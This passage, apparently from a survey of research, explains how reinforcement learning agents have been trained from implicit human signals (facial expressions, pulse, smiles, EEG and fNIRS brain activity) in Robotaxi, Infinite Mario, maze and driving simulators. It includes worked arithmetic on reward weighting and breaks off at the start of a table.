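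Cui and colleagues trained the network only on moments when the reward was not zero, so it can estimate which of three events happened but not whether any event happened. The agent needs information about when it hit an object and what type of object it was. Having this information makes credit assignment much easier than in Maze, where a signal could refer to any recent move.

### When people react, and what a smile means

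In the hand-marked videos, reactions across all gestures tended to start between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Frowns were associated with losses and nods with gains, and both most often began about 1.5 seconds after the event.

The researchers used this range to choose candidate time windows for the network, then selected the best one with an automatic search. The selected window starts at the event, so the final network largely makes no use of anticipatory reactions. This is possibly because the taxi often changed course, so an early wince could precede either a crash or a near miss. Every estimate also comes late, because the network can't produce one until the window ends.

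Smiles made up a large share of all gestures but did not correlate strongly with either gains or losses. This contradicts the assumption behind the robot car's +1 for a happy face, and it is a warning for any method that rewards an agent for making people smile. However, the evidence comes from only one task, and nobody checked how well the two annotators agreed, because the labels were only meant to help with training. Cui and colleagues say the finding may be specific to their setting, although it agrees with earlier research on the many meanings of smiles.

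They also found that the timing of most gestures looked very similar for roadblocks and parked cars. People may well react differently to losing $1 and losing $5, but the difference is barely visible in individual gestures.

### How well people can read the same faces

Before they relied on a network, six of the researchers tested whether they could infer the rewards from participants' faces themselves. Each watched part of one episode from every participant, with the participant's face shown next to the game. Coloured squares hid what the objects were, and the researcher had to rank the three colours by reward.

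The score was *Kendall's τ*, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random guesses average 0. Three objects form three pairs, so a ranking that puts the passenger first but swaps the two penalties scores 1/3. Someone who always recognized the passenger and guessed between the penalties would average 0.67.

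None of the six did that well. Their averages were 0.57, 0.29, 0.26, 0.22, 0.10 and −0.18, and only the best result stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing six people. The faces therefore contain enough information for one person to clearly beat chance, but most people extract little of it. When the researchers later ran the network on the same episodes, it mostly did poorly on the participants whom the human judges had also found hard to read.

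### Updating a belief over six assignments

A single estimate from a face is too unreliable to act on, so the agent combines many of them. It knows that one type of object is worth +6, one −1 and one −5, but not which is which. There are six possible assignments, and the agent keeps a probability for each. After each event it updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

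Here m is an assignment, q is the event and x is the person's reaction. The agent checks which reward m gives to the object it has just hit, then multiplies the old probability of m by the probability the network gave to that reward.

Suppose all six assignments start with probability 1/6. The taxi picks up a passenger, and from the watcher's face the network predicts a reward of +6 with probability 0.5, −1 with 0.2 and −5 with 0.3. The taxi then hits a roadblock, and the network predicts the same three rewards with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

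| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Product of the two estimates | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.29 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.29 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.17 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.11 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.09 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.70, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability that the passenger is worth +6 rises from 0.33 to 0.57. But the two assignments that give the passenger +6 are equally likely, because the network gave −1 and −5 the same probability for the roadblock. More evidence of the same kind does not separate them. After four such pairs of events, the probability that the passenger is worth +6 reaches 0.92, still split evenly between the two assignments.

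A small but consistent difference would separate them. If the network gave the roadblock 0.45 for −1 and 0.35 for −5 every time, the correct assignment would be about twelve times as likely as the alternative after ten roadblocks. But the rule treats every reaction as independent evidence, so if someone habitually frowned harder at roadblocks than at parked cars, the agent would become confident in the wrong assignment.

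Multiplying the estimates this way also assumes that the three rewards were about equally common in the training data. If passengers had been much more common, the network's estimates would have been biased towards +6 whatever the face looked like. The taxi chose its plans at random, which kept the number of examples of each reward roughly equal.

Cui and colleagues used held-out recordings to test how well the agent recovers from a bad starting belief. It recovered the true ranking from four of the six starting beliefs they tried. The hardest to correct gave a probability of 0.9 to the assignment with the two penalties swapped. A belief that favoured the exact reverse of the true ranking was easier to correct, presumably because reactions to passengers contradict a reversed ranking but give no information about the order of the penalties.

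Confusing roadblocks with parked cars does little harm to the agent's driving. An agent that has learned only that passengers are worth +6 avoids everything else, and it loses points only when it has to choose between a roadblock and a parked car. But once it drives that well, it rarely hits either, so it gathers little evidence that could help it tell them apart.

### Three tests of the reaction mapping

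In the first test, the network had to rank the three rewards using recordings held out of training. The researchers set aside one randomly chosen episode per participant, trained on the rest and averaged the scores of four training runs. The rankings were significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024, or p = 0.0207 without the hand-marked gestures). The training data included other episodes from the same 17 people, so this test does not show that the network can interpret the reactions of new people.

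The second test used ten new observers and a taxi that learned while they watched. The taxi updated its belief after each event and drove as if the most likely assignment were true. It never received the task reward, which the researchers used only to score it. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers ran these sessions in their homes with friends. The observers were unpaid and had no practice drive, which the researchers suspect made the results worse.

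The paper's main text and appendix give different counts for these ten sessions. According to the main text, the taxi earned more than a random policy in nine sessions, and the assignments that lead to optimal driving had the highest probability at the end of seven. According to the appendix, the return was positive in nine sessions and significantly above the random policy in eight of them, but the belief settled on the two assignments with the passenger at +6 in only three sessions.

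Seven sessions ended with a suitable assignment as the most probable, and three met the stricter requirement of ending with very little probability left on the other four assignments. The taxi can drive well without that certainty because it acts on whichever assignment is most probable. In the worked example, it would already go for passengers after two events. *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) repeats only the counts of nine and seven.

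Seven out of ten is better than chance. If the faces contained no information, the passenger would rank first in about a third of sessions, and the probability of seven or more successes would be about 2%. But the taxi had little to learn, whereas the agent in Maze had to learn what to do on every square. The taxi could see the whole map and could already plan a route for any given assignment. It only had to use the faces to pick one of six assignments, which takes about 2.6 bits of information, and telling the passenger from the other two objects takes 1.6.

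For the third test, the researchers applied the network to a real robot arm that sorted objects into a recycling bin. The arm earned 2 points for a can and lost 1 for anything else. It performed eight fixed movements, each under 20 seconds, and 14 of the original participants each watched seven of them. People were likely to react to the arm's whole attempt to move an object, so the short time window used for Robotaxi was no longer suitable. The researchers therefore used only the network's estimate of whether a reaction was positive or negative, and averaged it over the whole movement and all viewers.

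The resulting ranking of the eight movements agreed with their true returns at τ = 0.70 (p = 0.034), and the three highest scores all went to movements that involved a can. This is encouraging because the network had been trained only on reactions to the simulated taxi. But the test covered only eight movements, and the training data had included the same viewers' faces. Averaging also removes information about when the arm went wrong, so the scores can be used to rank attempts but not to identify which part the robot should change.

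### Why predicting action values failed

Unlike rewards, action values measure how good each move is, even when it earns nothing. Cui and colleagues also tried to predict three measures of this kind from faces: the action value Q, whether an action was optimal, and the *advantage* of an action, which is its value compared with the value of the state. In all three cases, the networks never beat a baseline that always predicts the average, and their errors on new data rose as soon as they began to fit the training data.

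The researchers suspect a problem they call *time-aliasing*. If the taxi turns away from a passenger and turns back on the next step, the first move is bad and the second good, so they need opposite labels. But the two time windows overlap and show nearly the same face. The network has to give different answers to almost identical inputs, which it can only do by memorizing the training examples. Rewards cause less trouble because they are sparse. Several steps without reward usually separate one event from the next, which made the faces easier to interpret.

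A second possible cause is that the researchers calculated the label values as if the task never ended, although each episode stops after 200 steps.

The failure matters most for tasks with delayed reward, where an agent needs to know early whether a move will lead to reward. Robotaxi does not test this because, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, its actions have no large long-term effect on the return. A wrong turn wastes a few steps and a crash loses a few points, after which a new object appears and the taxi continues. No action is like picking up the key in the key-and-door task, which leads to reward only if several later actions are also right. The experiment therefore shows that faces can help when reward is rare, but it provides little evidence about delayed reward. The researchers suggest that new tasks could test whether faces predict long-term returns.

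### Infinite Mario: faces that were meant to teach

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues studied people who knew they were teaching. They recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam and obtained usable data from 498. Each visitor had up to 15 minutes to train a TAMER agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros, by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad.

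The game awards 100 points for finishing a level and 1 for each coin or defeated monster. Dying costs 10 points and each step 0.01. Most of the score therefore comes from a single event at the end of a long run. When the lead researcher trained the agent with key presses, it reached 120 points in 12 episodes. An agent that learned from the score with SARSA, a standard algorithm that uses the basic learning rule described earlier, needed about 500 episodes. Visitors gave plenty of feedback at first but much less later, so the researchers wanted to know whether facial expressions could replace key presses.

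The researchers divided the visitors into four groups. They told two groups that happy and sad expressions would also count as reward. This was untrue, and only key presses trained the agent, because the researchers considered it too difficult to read faces reliably in real time in a museum. Two groups saw a leaderboard with the scores of family members or friends who were training agents in the same room. Afterwards, the researchers used a neural network to predict whether each key press was positive or negative from the two seconds of video around it.

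| Group | Visitors | Key presses classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no leaderboard | 109 | 66% |
| Told to use their faces | 100 | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 73% |
| Both | 154 | 78% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, and the network had never seen the people it was tested on. The instruction made faces easier to read, apparently because people exaggerated their expressions. But the leaderboard on its own helped slightly more, and it increased movement across almost the whole face. This supports the idea behind the poker chips in Robotaxi, that people who care about the outcome show it on their faces. It also suggests that accuracy will drop among users who have no stake in the result.

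The Mario study labeled its network's training data with the feedback the person meant to give the agent, while the Robotaxi study used the task's reward. The Robotaxi method therefore needed no deliberate feedback, but it relied on the assumption that observers wanted what the task rewarded. Neither network had to detect when a reaction worth interpreting was taking place, because key presses marked those moments in Mario and the taxi hitting an object marked them in Robotaxi. An agent in Mario that learned from faces alone would not have key presses to mark the right moments.

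Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded sessions and replaced each key press with the network's prediction. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, the agents reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when they learned from the true sign of each key press. In the other three groups, the predictions were only a little better than random feedback.

That is a weaker result than the accuracy would suggest. By the same arithmetic as for the robot car's misread faces, random errors at 73% accuracy would leave 46% of the signal's strength, enough for slow learning. The replays lasted only 2,800 steps, so slow learning may partly explain the result. The errors may also have clustered in particular people or at important moments. Li and colleagues point out that the timing of correct predictions matters as well as their number. The situations in the replay also came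 from the original session, so an agent that learned something wrong never experienced the consequences.

In all four groups the score rose at first and then fell, even with real key presses. The researchers observed that visitors began by teaching Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level, and later tried to teach more complex behaviour such as picking up mushrooms. Mushrooms earn no points, and collecting them meant unlearning always running right. Part of the drop therefore came from trainers wanting behaviour that the task didn't reward. Scoring agents only by the task reward would count this as a failure to learn, even if the agent was following its trainer.

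### What followed from Robotaxi

Robotaxi does not seem to have become a common benchmark. The data may be hard to share because they are pictures of people's faces. *Dataset for Paper "The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback"* (2020) lists the images with each step's reward and optimality, but researchers have to request access, and the licence excludes commercial use. Testing a new learning agent also requires new observers, because the recorded faces react to what the original taxi did.

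Kate Candon, who studies human-robot interaction, says in an AIhub interview (*Interview with Kate Candon*, 2025) that a lab mate's work on EMPATHIC drew her to implicit feedback. In an online study, she and her colleagues found that people's faces, gaze and head orientation predicted reasonably well which behaviour they preferred in an agent that played a game with them.

Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, compared the Robotaxi recordings with two new data sets of their own. Unlike the Robotaxi observers, the people in these data sets took part in the task with a physical robot and gave explicit ratings. In the first data set, 72 people played six games of Space Invaders with a robot that sometimes crossed to their side of the screen to help. Their faces moved significantly more on the robot's first visit in the third game than on its third visit in the fourth game. In the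 second, a robot photographer took pictures of 40 people, who also became slightly less expressive as the session went on, though time explained little of the variation.

A fixed reaction mapping does not allow for such a decline. If people frown less when the taxi hits its fortieth parked car than when it hits its first, the network will rate the later crashes as milder or misclassify them altogether. Cui and colleagues had listed changing expectations as a factor their model ignores. Candon and colleagues conclude that future models should account for the history of the interaction.

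*Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) concludes that adapting to emotion alone is insufficient when a robot has a task to do. It describes a robot waiter that learned how to approach people from either an implicit reward, based on their facial expressions, or an explicit one, based on their spoken responses. The study did not test a combination of the two. A waiter is a harder case than Robotaxi in one respect, because a guest may smile or frown for reasons unrelated to where the robot is standing.

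*Why the face?* (2025) explores whether a robot's errors can be detected from bystanders' reactions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses brain signals instead of faces and tries to fill the gaps between rewards, which EMPATHIC left unfilled. It converts the signals into a dense reward for a simulated robot arm that has to pick up an object and move it around an obstacle. The arm did significantly better with this reward than with a sparse one, and about as well as with a dense reward from the simulator.

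## A simulated car in a maze: pulse, smiles and brain signals as reward

The Robotaxi network could interpret facial expressions only after the taxi had hit something, so the agent learned nothing from the steps in between. A pulse sensor records continuously, and a driver's pulse can change before anything goes wrong. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) measured the pulse of people driving a simulated car through a maze and trained a neural network to predict it from the camera image. They then used the predictions as part of a learning agent's reward. Later studies in simulated worlds used smiles and brain activity.

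### One maze with three tasks

McDuff and Kapoor built the maze out of walls and ramps in AirSim, a simulator for autonomous vehicles. The agent receives images from a camera on the car and chooses from a fixed set of steering angles. All three tasks use the same maze and differ only in the reward.

| Task | Task reward | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | the car's current velocity, at every step | dense |
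| Distance | the straight-line distance from the start, at every step | dense |
| Goal | 10 for reaching the goal | sparse |

In every task, a collision gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode, so the crash penalty is sparse even where the rest of the reward is dense. In the speed task, for example, a car heading for a wall at full speed earns the maximum reward until it hits.

### Turning a pulse into a reward

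When people are frightened or tense, the body sends less blood to the fingers and more to the muscles and vital organs. An optical sensor on a fingertip records this as a smaller pulse wave. Four licensed drivers each wore such a sensor for about 20 minutes while they looked for the exit of the maze. The researchers rescaled each recording so that the height of the pulse wave ran from 0 to 1, with low values indicating stress. They trained a network to predict this value, the *pulse amplitude*, from the camera image.

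The agent's reward mixes the task reward r with the predicted amplitude r̃:

$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{r}$$

At λ = 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN agent that learns only from the task reward, and at λ = 0 it learns only from the predicted pulse.

The pulse can help with delay because stress often shows before a crash. In one recording, a driver swerved around an obstacle and hit a wall, and the pulse wave began to shrink before the impact. If the predicted amplitude drops from 0.8 to 0.3 five steps before a crash, then at λ = 0.25 the agent loses 0.375 points at each of those steps. With the task reward alone, an agent using the basic learning rule would need several more crashes before the values of those steps fell. The pulse term also drops in a near miss, which brings no crash penalty.

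The body also takes time to respond. McDuff and Kapoor matched images and pulse by clock time, which does not correct for this delay, so the network may have learned to link some of the stress to images from just after the danger.

### How a steady signal can outweigh the goal

The predicted amplitude is small, but the car receives it at every step and receives the goal reward only once. At λ = 0.25, a 100-step drive with a mean predicted amplitude of 0.8 collects 0.75 × 0.8 × 100 = 60 points from the pulse term. Reaching the goal adds 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points. Without discounting, five more steps of calm driving add 3 points, more than reaching the goal does.

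The table compares this drive with two invented alternatives. In one, the car stays in an open part of the maze, where the mean amplitude is 0.9. In the other, it takes a tight route, where the mean amplitude is 0.7, and crashes.

| Drive | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal after 100 steps | 80 | 62.5 | 27.5 | 10 |
| Stays in the open for 100 steps | 90 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
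| Crashes after 50 steps | 35 | 23.75 | 1.25 | −10 |

With these numbers, driving to the goal earns more reward than staying in the open only if λ is above 0.5. This explains McDuff and Kapoor's finding that agents with a low λ stayed safe by barely moving. If reaching the goal also ended the episode, agents would have an even stronger incentive to stay away from it.

The pulse term is never negative, so it rewards the car for surviving longer. At λ = 0.25, the crash penalty is only 2.5 points, which is less than the pulse reward the car loses by ending the run early. The pulse term is not potential-based shaping, so adding it may change the best policy.

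The same λ has a different effect when the task reward is dense. A car with a velocity of 5 earns 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 points per step from the speed task, about twice what it gets from the pulse term. If it stops, the speed reward immediately drops to zero. McDuff and Kapoor also found that the best λ differed between tasks, which they attributed to differences in the reward structure.

### What the maze experiments found

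McDuff and Kapoor averaged ten training runs for each setting and compared the agents by task reward. In all three tasks, agents learned faster with a suitable mix of the two rewards than with either reward alone. Intermediate values of λ, such as 0.25, gave the best compromise between learning quickly and doing the task well. With a higher λ, the agents eventually did the task better but needed longer training.

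The value 0.25 worked in the goal task even though staying in the open earns more reward in the example. Staying in the open earns more there only because it is calmer. If two routes are equally calm, the one that reaches the goal still scores higher because of the 2.5 points for the goal. A car that survives longer also sees more of the maze, which gives it a better chance of finding the goal for the first time.

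The researchers used episode length to measure caution, because a collision ends the episode. Low values of λ produced longer episodes earlier in training. The cars were crashing later, but a car that hardly moves also has long episodes, so episode length has to be interpreted together with the task reward. In the distance task, episodes did not get longer with training, because the cars learned to drive faster as well as further.

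In another experiment, the researchers reduced the weight of the pulse as training went on. They set λ to 1 − 1/N in episode N, so the agent learned only from the pulse in the first episode and equally from both rewards in the second. In the tenth episode, the 100-step drive from the example would earn 8 points from the pulse term and 9 from the goal. In the speed task, agents with this schedule had longer episodes than agents with λ fixed at 0.25. The pulse therefore seems most useful at the start of training, before the agent has learned anything about driving.

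To test whether the network had learned only to recognize nearby walls, McDuff and Kapoor replaced the pulse term with 1 − e^(−d), where d is the exact distance to the wall. In the speed task, agents with this reward earned less and crashed sooner than agents with the pulse network. The researchers believe the network also captures other dangers, such as turning too fast and rolling over.

However, the distance reward was not a strong baseline. If d is in metres, the formula gives 0.63 at one metre, 0.95 at three and 0.99 at five. The reward barely changes until the car is very close to a wall, so it provides little warning. A formula that varied more at longer range might have done better.

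The main results also rely on one driver's network, which may have predicted no better than a constant guess. It was the least accurate of the four, with a root mean squared error of 0.189, compared with 0.100 to 0.116 for the other three. Random guesses had an error of 0.339 for this driver. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18 (the square root of 0.339² − 1/12), slightly lower than the network's. McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other drivers' networks, two of which were clearly better than a constant guess by this calculation.

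The study did not test a constant reward of, say, 0.8 per step, which would have shown how much of the benefit comes from rewarding the car for surviving. The weaker results with the nearly constant distance reward suggest that the pulse network contributed something beyond this.

The experiment also gives little evidence of how people would respond to a learning agent, because nobody watched the agent while it learned. The drivers reacted to their own driving, and the network was tested on later parts of the same drives. When the agent got into situations that no driver had been in, nobody was there to correct the network's predictions.

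### Smiles as a reason to explore

The pulse reward discourages danger, but it doesn't reward the car for seeing new places. Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, tried using smiles to reward exploration. They filmed five drivers in a simulated maze for an average of 11 minutes each. The drivers' only instruction was to explore. OpenFace 2.0, the program that Cui and colleagues had used, estimated the probability that the driver was smiling. A network then learned to predict that probability from the view in front of the car.

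Smiles did not track reward in Robotaxi, but in the maze study the researchers used them only as a rough sign of enjoyment during exploration and did not claim to model why people smile.

They started with a policy that imitated a human driver and chose among five steering angles. For each angle, they predicted the smile from the view in that direction, multiplied it by a fixed weight and added it to the imitation policy's score. The car then took the angle with the highest total. This avoided reinforcement learning, which would have taken a very large number of episodes. Like TAMER, the method does not add up future rewards, so the car cannot plan a route to a distant place that might be more enjoyable.

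To compare policies, the researchers let each one drive for 2,000 seconds at 2.5 metres per second and moved the car to a random place after every crash. They also combined the pulse reward from *Visceral Machines* with the same imitation policy.

| Policy | Mean time to a crash (s) | Area covered per episode (m²) | Area covered per second (m²) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | 7.6 | 108 | 14.2 | 230 |
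| Straight ahead | 8.3 | 115 | 13.9 | 206 |
| Imitation | 52.9 | 727 | 13.8 | 38 |
| Imitation and pulse | 87.6 | 953 | 10.9 | 23 |
| Imitation and smiles | 79.8 | 1,059 | 13.3 | 27 |

The pulse policy crashed least, and the smile policy covered the most ground per episode. The area covered per second helps explain the difference. The researchers counted everything within three metres of the car as covered, so a car that never returns to the same place covers about 15 m² per second. The smile policy came close to that, but the pulse policy covered only about 11 m² per second. The car could not stop in this test, but it could stay safe by driving over ground it had already covered.

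The collision counts are less conclusive. If crashes happen independently, the difference between two such counts typically varies by seven or eight through chance alone. The difference of four between pulse and smiles therefore means very little, and even the difference of eleven between smiles and plain imitation could be partly due to chance.

Zadok and colleagues also tested whether exploration produced useful images for training other networks. As the car drove, a network learned to compress each image into eight numbers and reconstruct it. The researchers then adapted this network to estimate depth, label the parts of a scene and turn sketches into images. They averaged the results over 30 trials. With the smile policy, the network needed about half as many episodes to reach a given error in scene labelling as it did with plain imitation.

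Part of this gain comes from longer episodes. The smile policy's episodes lasted 51% longer, so half as many still provided about three quarters of the driving time. Variety probably mattered too, because episode length cannot explain why the pulse policy's images led to slower learning when its episodes were even longer.

### Error signals from the brain

Pulse and smiles show how a person feels in a situation, but not which action was wrong. Brain activity can be more specific. *Electroencephalography* (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When someone sees a mistake, the recording often shows a characteristic change called an *error-related potential* within a second, without the person having to press a button or move.

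*Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used this signal to help a simulated robot reach a goal in a room with obstacles. The robot could move forward 30 centimetres or turn 30 degrees left or right. It earned 100 points at the goal, lost 100 for a collision and lost 1 for every other step. The best route took 17 to 19 steps, and an episode ended after 120 steps.

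This reward can encourage the wrong behavior before the robot has found the goal. Without discounting, the robot loses 120 points if it wanders until the time limit, but only slightly more than 100 if it crashes almost immediately. At a discount factor of 0.99, it loses about 70 points by wandering, which becomes the better option. Neither case gives the robot a reason to approach the goal. In the experiments, agents that learned from the sparse reward alone either failed to avoid obstacles or did not get closer to the goal.

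The method has three steps:

1. The person watches a robot act at random for about 20 minutes. A shortest-path algorithm determines which actions are correct, and a network learns to distinguish the brain's response to correct and wrong actions.
2. The person watches for another 25 minutes while the robot learns which actions avoid an error response. This provides 1,000 labels.
3. The robot learns from the sparse task reward. At first, it uses the policy learned from the person in 80% of episodes. This share falls to zero halfway through training.

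The robot acted only once every 1.5 seconds, and the network used the first 0.8 seconds of EEG after each action. The slow pace made credit assignment easy, because each response belonged to one action. It also meant that collecting feedback took a lot of the person's time, so the person took part only before the main training.

In this method, the brain signal only influences where the robot explores. It is not part of the reward, so it cannot outweigh the goal as the pulse can. If the person's policy is poor, the robot may explore badly, but it still learns from the correct task reward.

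Akinola and colleagues first tested the method with simulated feedback that was right 55%, 60% or 70% of the time. At 60% and 70%, the robot learned about as well as it did with a hand-designed dense reward based on its distance and direction to the goal. They then tested seven people. The method worked for the five whose brain responses the network classified with 60% to 67% accuracy, but failed for the two with 56% and 57%.

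Small differences in accuracy matter a lot at this level. If errors are random, 60% accuracy leaves 20% of the signal's strength and 56% leaves 12%, so the person at 56% would have to provide nearly three times as many labels for the same confidence. The evidence comes from an easy version of the task, with a fixed goal and starting points within a 20 by 20 centimetre square, so the robot essentially had to learn a single route.

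### Labelling fewer moves

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) added the brain signal to the reward in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*. Five people watched agents play simple games, including a 10 by 10 maze in which the task reward depended only on winning or losing. In the simplest version, a person watched every step of training, and the agent lost points whenever the network detected an error response. This sped up learning but required an average of about 2,070 labels, or 52 minutes of watching at 1.5 seconds per move.

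In their main method, people watched only 10 or 20 recorded games before training began. The researchers used the resulting labels to estimate how valuable the person considered each move, and derived an extra reward from these estimates. Using 20 games cut the number of labels by 76% to about 506, which take less than 13 minutes to collect. The researchers report that the method made training 2.25 times as fast as learning without feedback.

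They multiplied the extra reward by 3 at the start and reduced this factor to about 1.1 after 80 episodes and 0.15 after 240. The person's influence therefore fades, as in DQN-TAMER. In tests with two people, training was less stable without this gradual reduction.

A network that detects error responses must be trained on examples of known mistakes, which are hard to provide if nobody knows the right move. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the network on an easy game, in which the agent moves a cart to catch falling eggs, and then used it in the maze. It gave a wrong move a higher error score than a right one about 81% of the time, compared with 89% for a network trained on the maze itself.

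The researchers also argue that brain signals are better than button presses. Online workers labelled the moves of a maze agent, and the researchers excluded those who labelled fewer than half of the moves. The remaining workers correctly marked 53% of wrong moves when they had 1.5 seconds per move, and 22% when they had half a second. But the button presses came from paid online workers and the brain signals from volunteers in a laboratory, so differences in attention may explain part of the gap.

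The network's errors in reading the brain signal also depended on the type of wrong move, so they were not purely random. It detected 77% of wrong moves that took the agent to a new square and 72% of those that left it where it was.

### Recorded signals and slower ones

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, the 2025 robot-arm study, replayed EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot. At the end of training, agents trained with this signal succeeded in 39% of tests, compared with 54% for a dense reward and 0% for a sparse one. Giving the brain signal more weight improved learning further. But none of the 12 people had seen the simulated arm, so the test has the same limitation as one with a simulated human.

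Another method, *functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (fNIRS), uses infrared light to measure blood flow in the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG but responds much more slowly. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a simulated robot, a lunar lander or the game Flappy Bird. The signal lagged by 5 to 7 seconds. Networks distinguished good from poor behaviour with an average F1 score of 67%, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The networks transferred poorly between people, although a small amount of data from the new person helped.

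In July 2026, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues used such recordings to train a simulated robot arm (*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*). Adding the signal to the reward helped little or not at all. The arm learned faster when the signal adjusted the action values directly, but this advantage shrank when the researchers added random errors to the signal. They suspect that changing the action values works better because it affects the policy most directly. The training labels came from a near-optimal program, so they do not show whether the people watching agreed with the program's judgements. The researchers left a proper treatment of the signal's delay to future work.

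### Brain responses in a driving simulator

Researchers have also begun to use bodily signals in more realistic driving simulators. Some of this work does not train an agent. *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025) estimates sources of stress from the heart, skin and breathing signals of 32 simulator drivers. *Siamese Network with Dual Attention for EEG-Driven Social Learning* (2025) proposes finding rare events worth learning from by using the brain signals of people who supervise automated cars.

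Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, turned the signal into a reward. They recorded EEG from people driving in virtual reality in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, the driver followed a car that braked without warning. The researchers looked for a brain response that peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. They recruited 32 people but could use data from only 20, because the others felt sick or were not engaged enough.

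As in *Visceral Machines*, a network learned to predict the bodily response from images, so nobody had to wear a sensor while the agent learned. The network predicted with 82% accuracy whether a scene would produce a strong response. But here the predicted brain response was a penalty of up to 1 point per step, so the agent could not collect points just by surviving. It also lost 100 points for a collision and 1 point for every step when it was almost stationary. It received a dense reward for keeping a suitable distance from the car in front.

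These rules make it harder for the brain signal to outweigh the task or for the car to stay safe by standing still. They also mean the study does not test whether the signal can replace a missing dense reward.

The researchers trained five agents for each method and scored them from 0 to 100 on how much of the route they completed and how often they crashed. In the braking scenario, agents averaged 79 with the brain penalty and 16 without it. In a left-turn scenario, the scores were 57 and 45. Agents whose reward model was trained on people's preferences between driving clips scored 66 in the braking scenario, but the results varied too much between runs to tell from five agents per method which of the two human signals was better.

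Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction network works only for the scenario it was trained on. The network may also have learned mainly to recognize that the car ahead was braking, since they measured the brain response from that moment. McDuff and Kapoor had compared their pulse network with a simple distance reward because of a similar concern. Comparing the brain-signal network with a penalty for approaching a braking car would show whether the drivers' brain activity added information not already available from the simulator.

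## What driving simulators reward, and how far an agent gets without human feedback

Human feedback is only worth collecting if it adds something to the reward that the simulator can compute by itself. Driving simulators such as MetaDrive and CARLA can compute a lot, because they track the route, the car's position on it and every collision. Researchers combine this information into very different rewards, and some agents now drive well after training on such rewards alone.

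### The terms of the reward

MetaDrive builds random road maps from pieces such as curves, roundabouts and ramps, and the agent has to drive from a starting point to a destination. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, use this reward at each step:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{dis} + 0.1\,R_{speed} - 0.4\,R_{yaw} - 0.4\,R_{steer} + R_{term}$$

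R_dis is the distance the car has moved forward since the last step, and R_speed is its speed as a fraction of the 80 km/h maximum. R_yaw is the change in heading and R_steer is the steering angle, and both terms discourage swerving. R_term is zero until the episode ends, when it becomes +10 if the car has reached the destination and −5 if it has left the lane.

The simulator counts collisions separately from this formula, adding 1 to a *cost* for each collision or departure from the lane. *Safe reinforcement learning* methods maximize the reward while trying to keep this cost below a limit, whereas ordinary methods ignore it.

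In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) also reward progress and speed at every step and count collisions separately, but their arrival bonus is 20. They use this reward to train agents for comparison and to score the results. Their own method, HACO, learns from human takeovers without any task reward.

The arrival bonus, the sparse part of the reward, contributes very little to the return. By the end of training, Hu and colleagues' agents earned about 350 points per episode, of which the bonus of 10 was about 3%. The human driver in the HACO study averaged 358 points, of which the bonus of 20 was less than 6%. Nearly all the rest came from dense terms.

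Rewards in CARLA vary more from study to study. Li, Peng and Zhou used a reward based on speed and road completion for a comparison agent. Roach, a popular CARLA agent, is rewarded for being close to a desired speed, position and orientation (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025, *CaRL*). A hand-written driving program computes these desired values, so the reward is similar to one for imitating that program.

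Lavington, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *TorchDriveEnv*, a lighter simulator that uses CARLA's maps. The car earns 1 point for every step in which it moves at least half a metre and 10 for each waypoint it reaches, with a small penalty for abrupt turns. All these rewards mix sparse and dense terms, though some of the studies describe their task as sparse.

### One route, three cars

Suppose a straight road is 300 metres long, the agent acts ten times a second and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. One car drives at 36 km/h and arrives after 300 steps. A second drives at the same speed but runs off the road halfway. A third drives at 3.6 km/h and covers only 100 metres before the episode ends. The table applies the formula above to each car, with distance in metres and no steering.

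| Car | Progress | Speed | End of episode | All terms | Arrival bonus alone |
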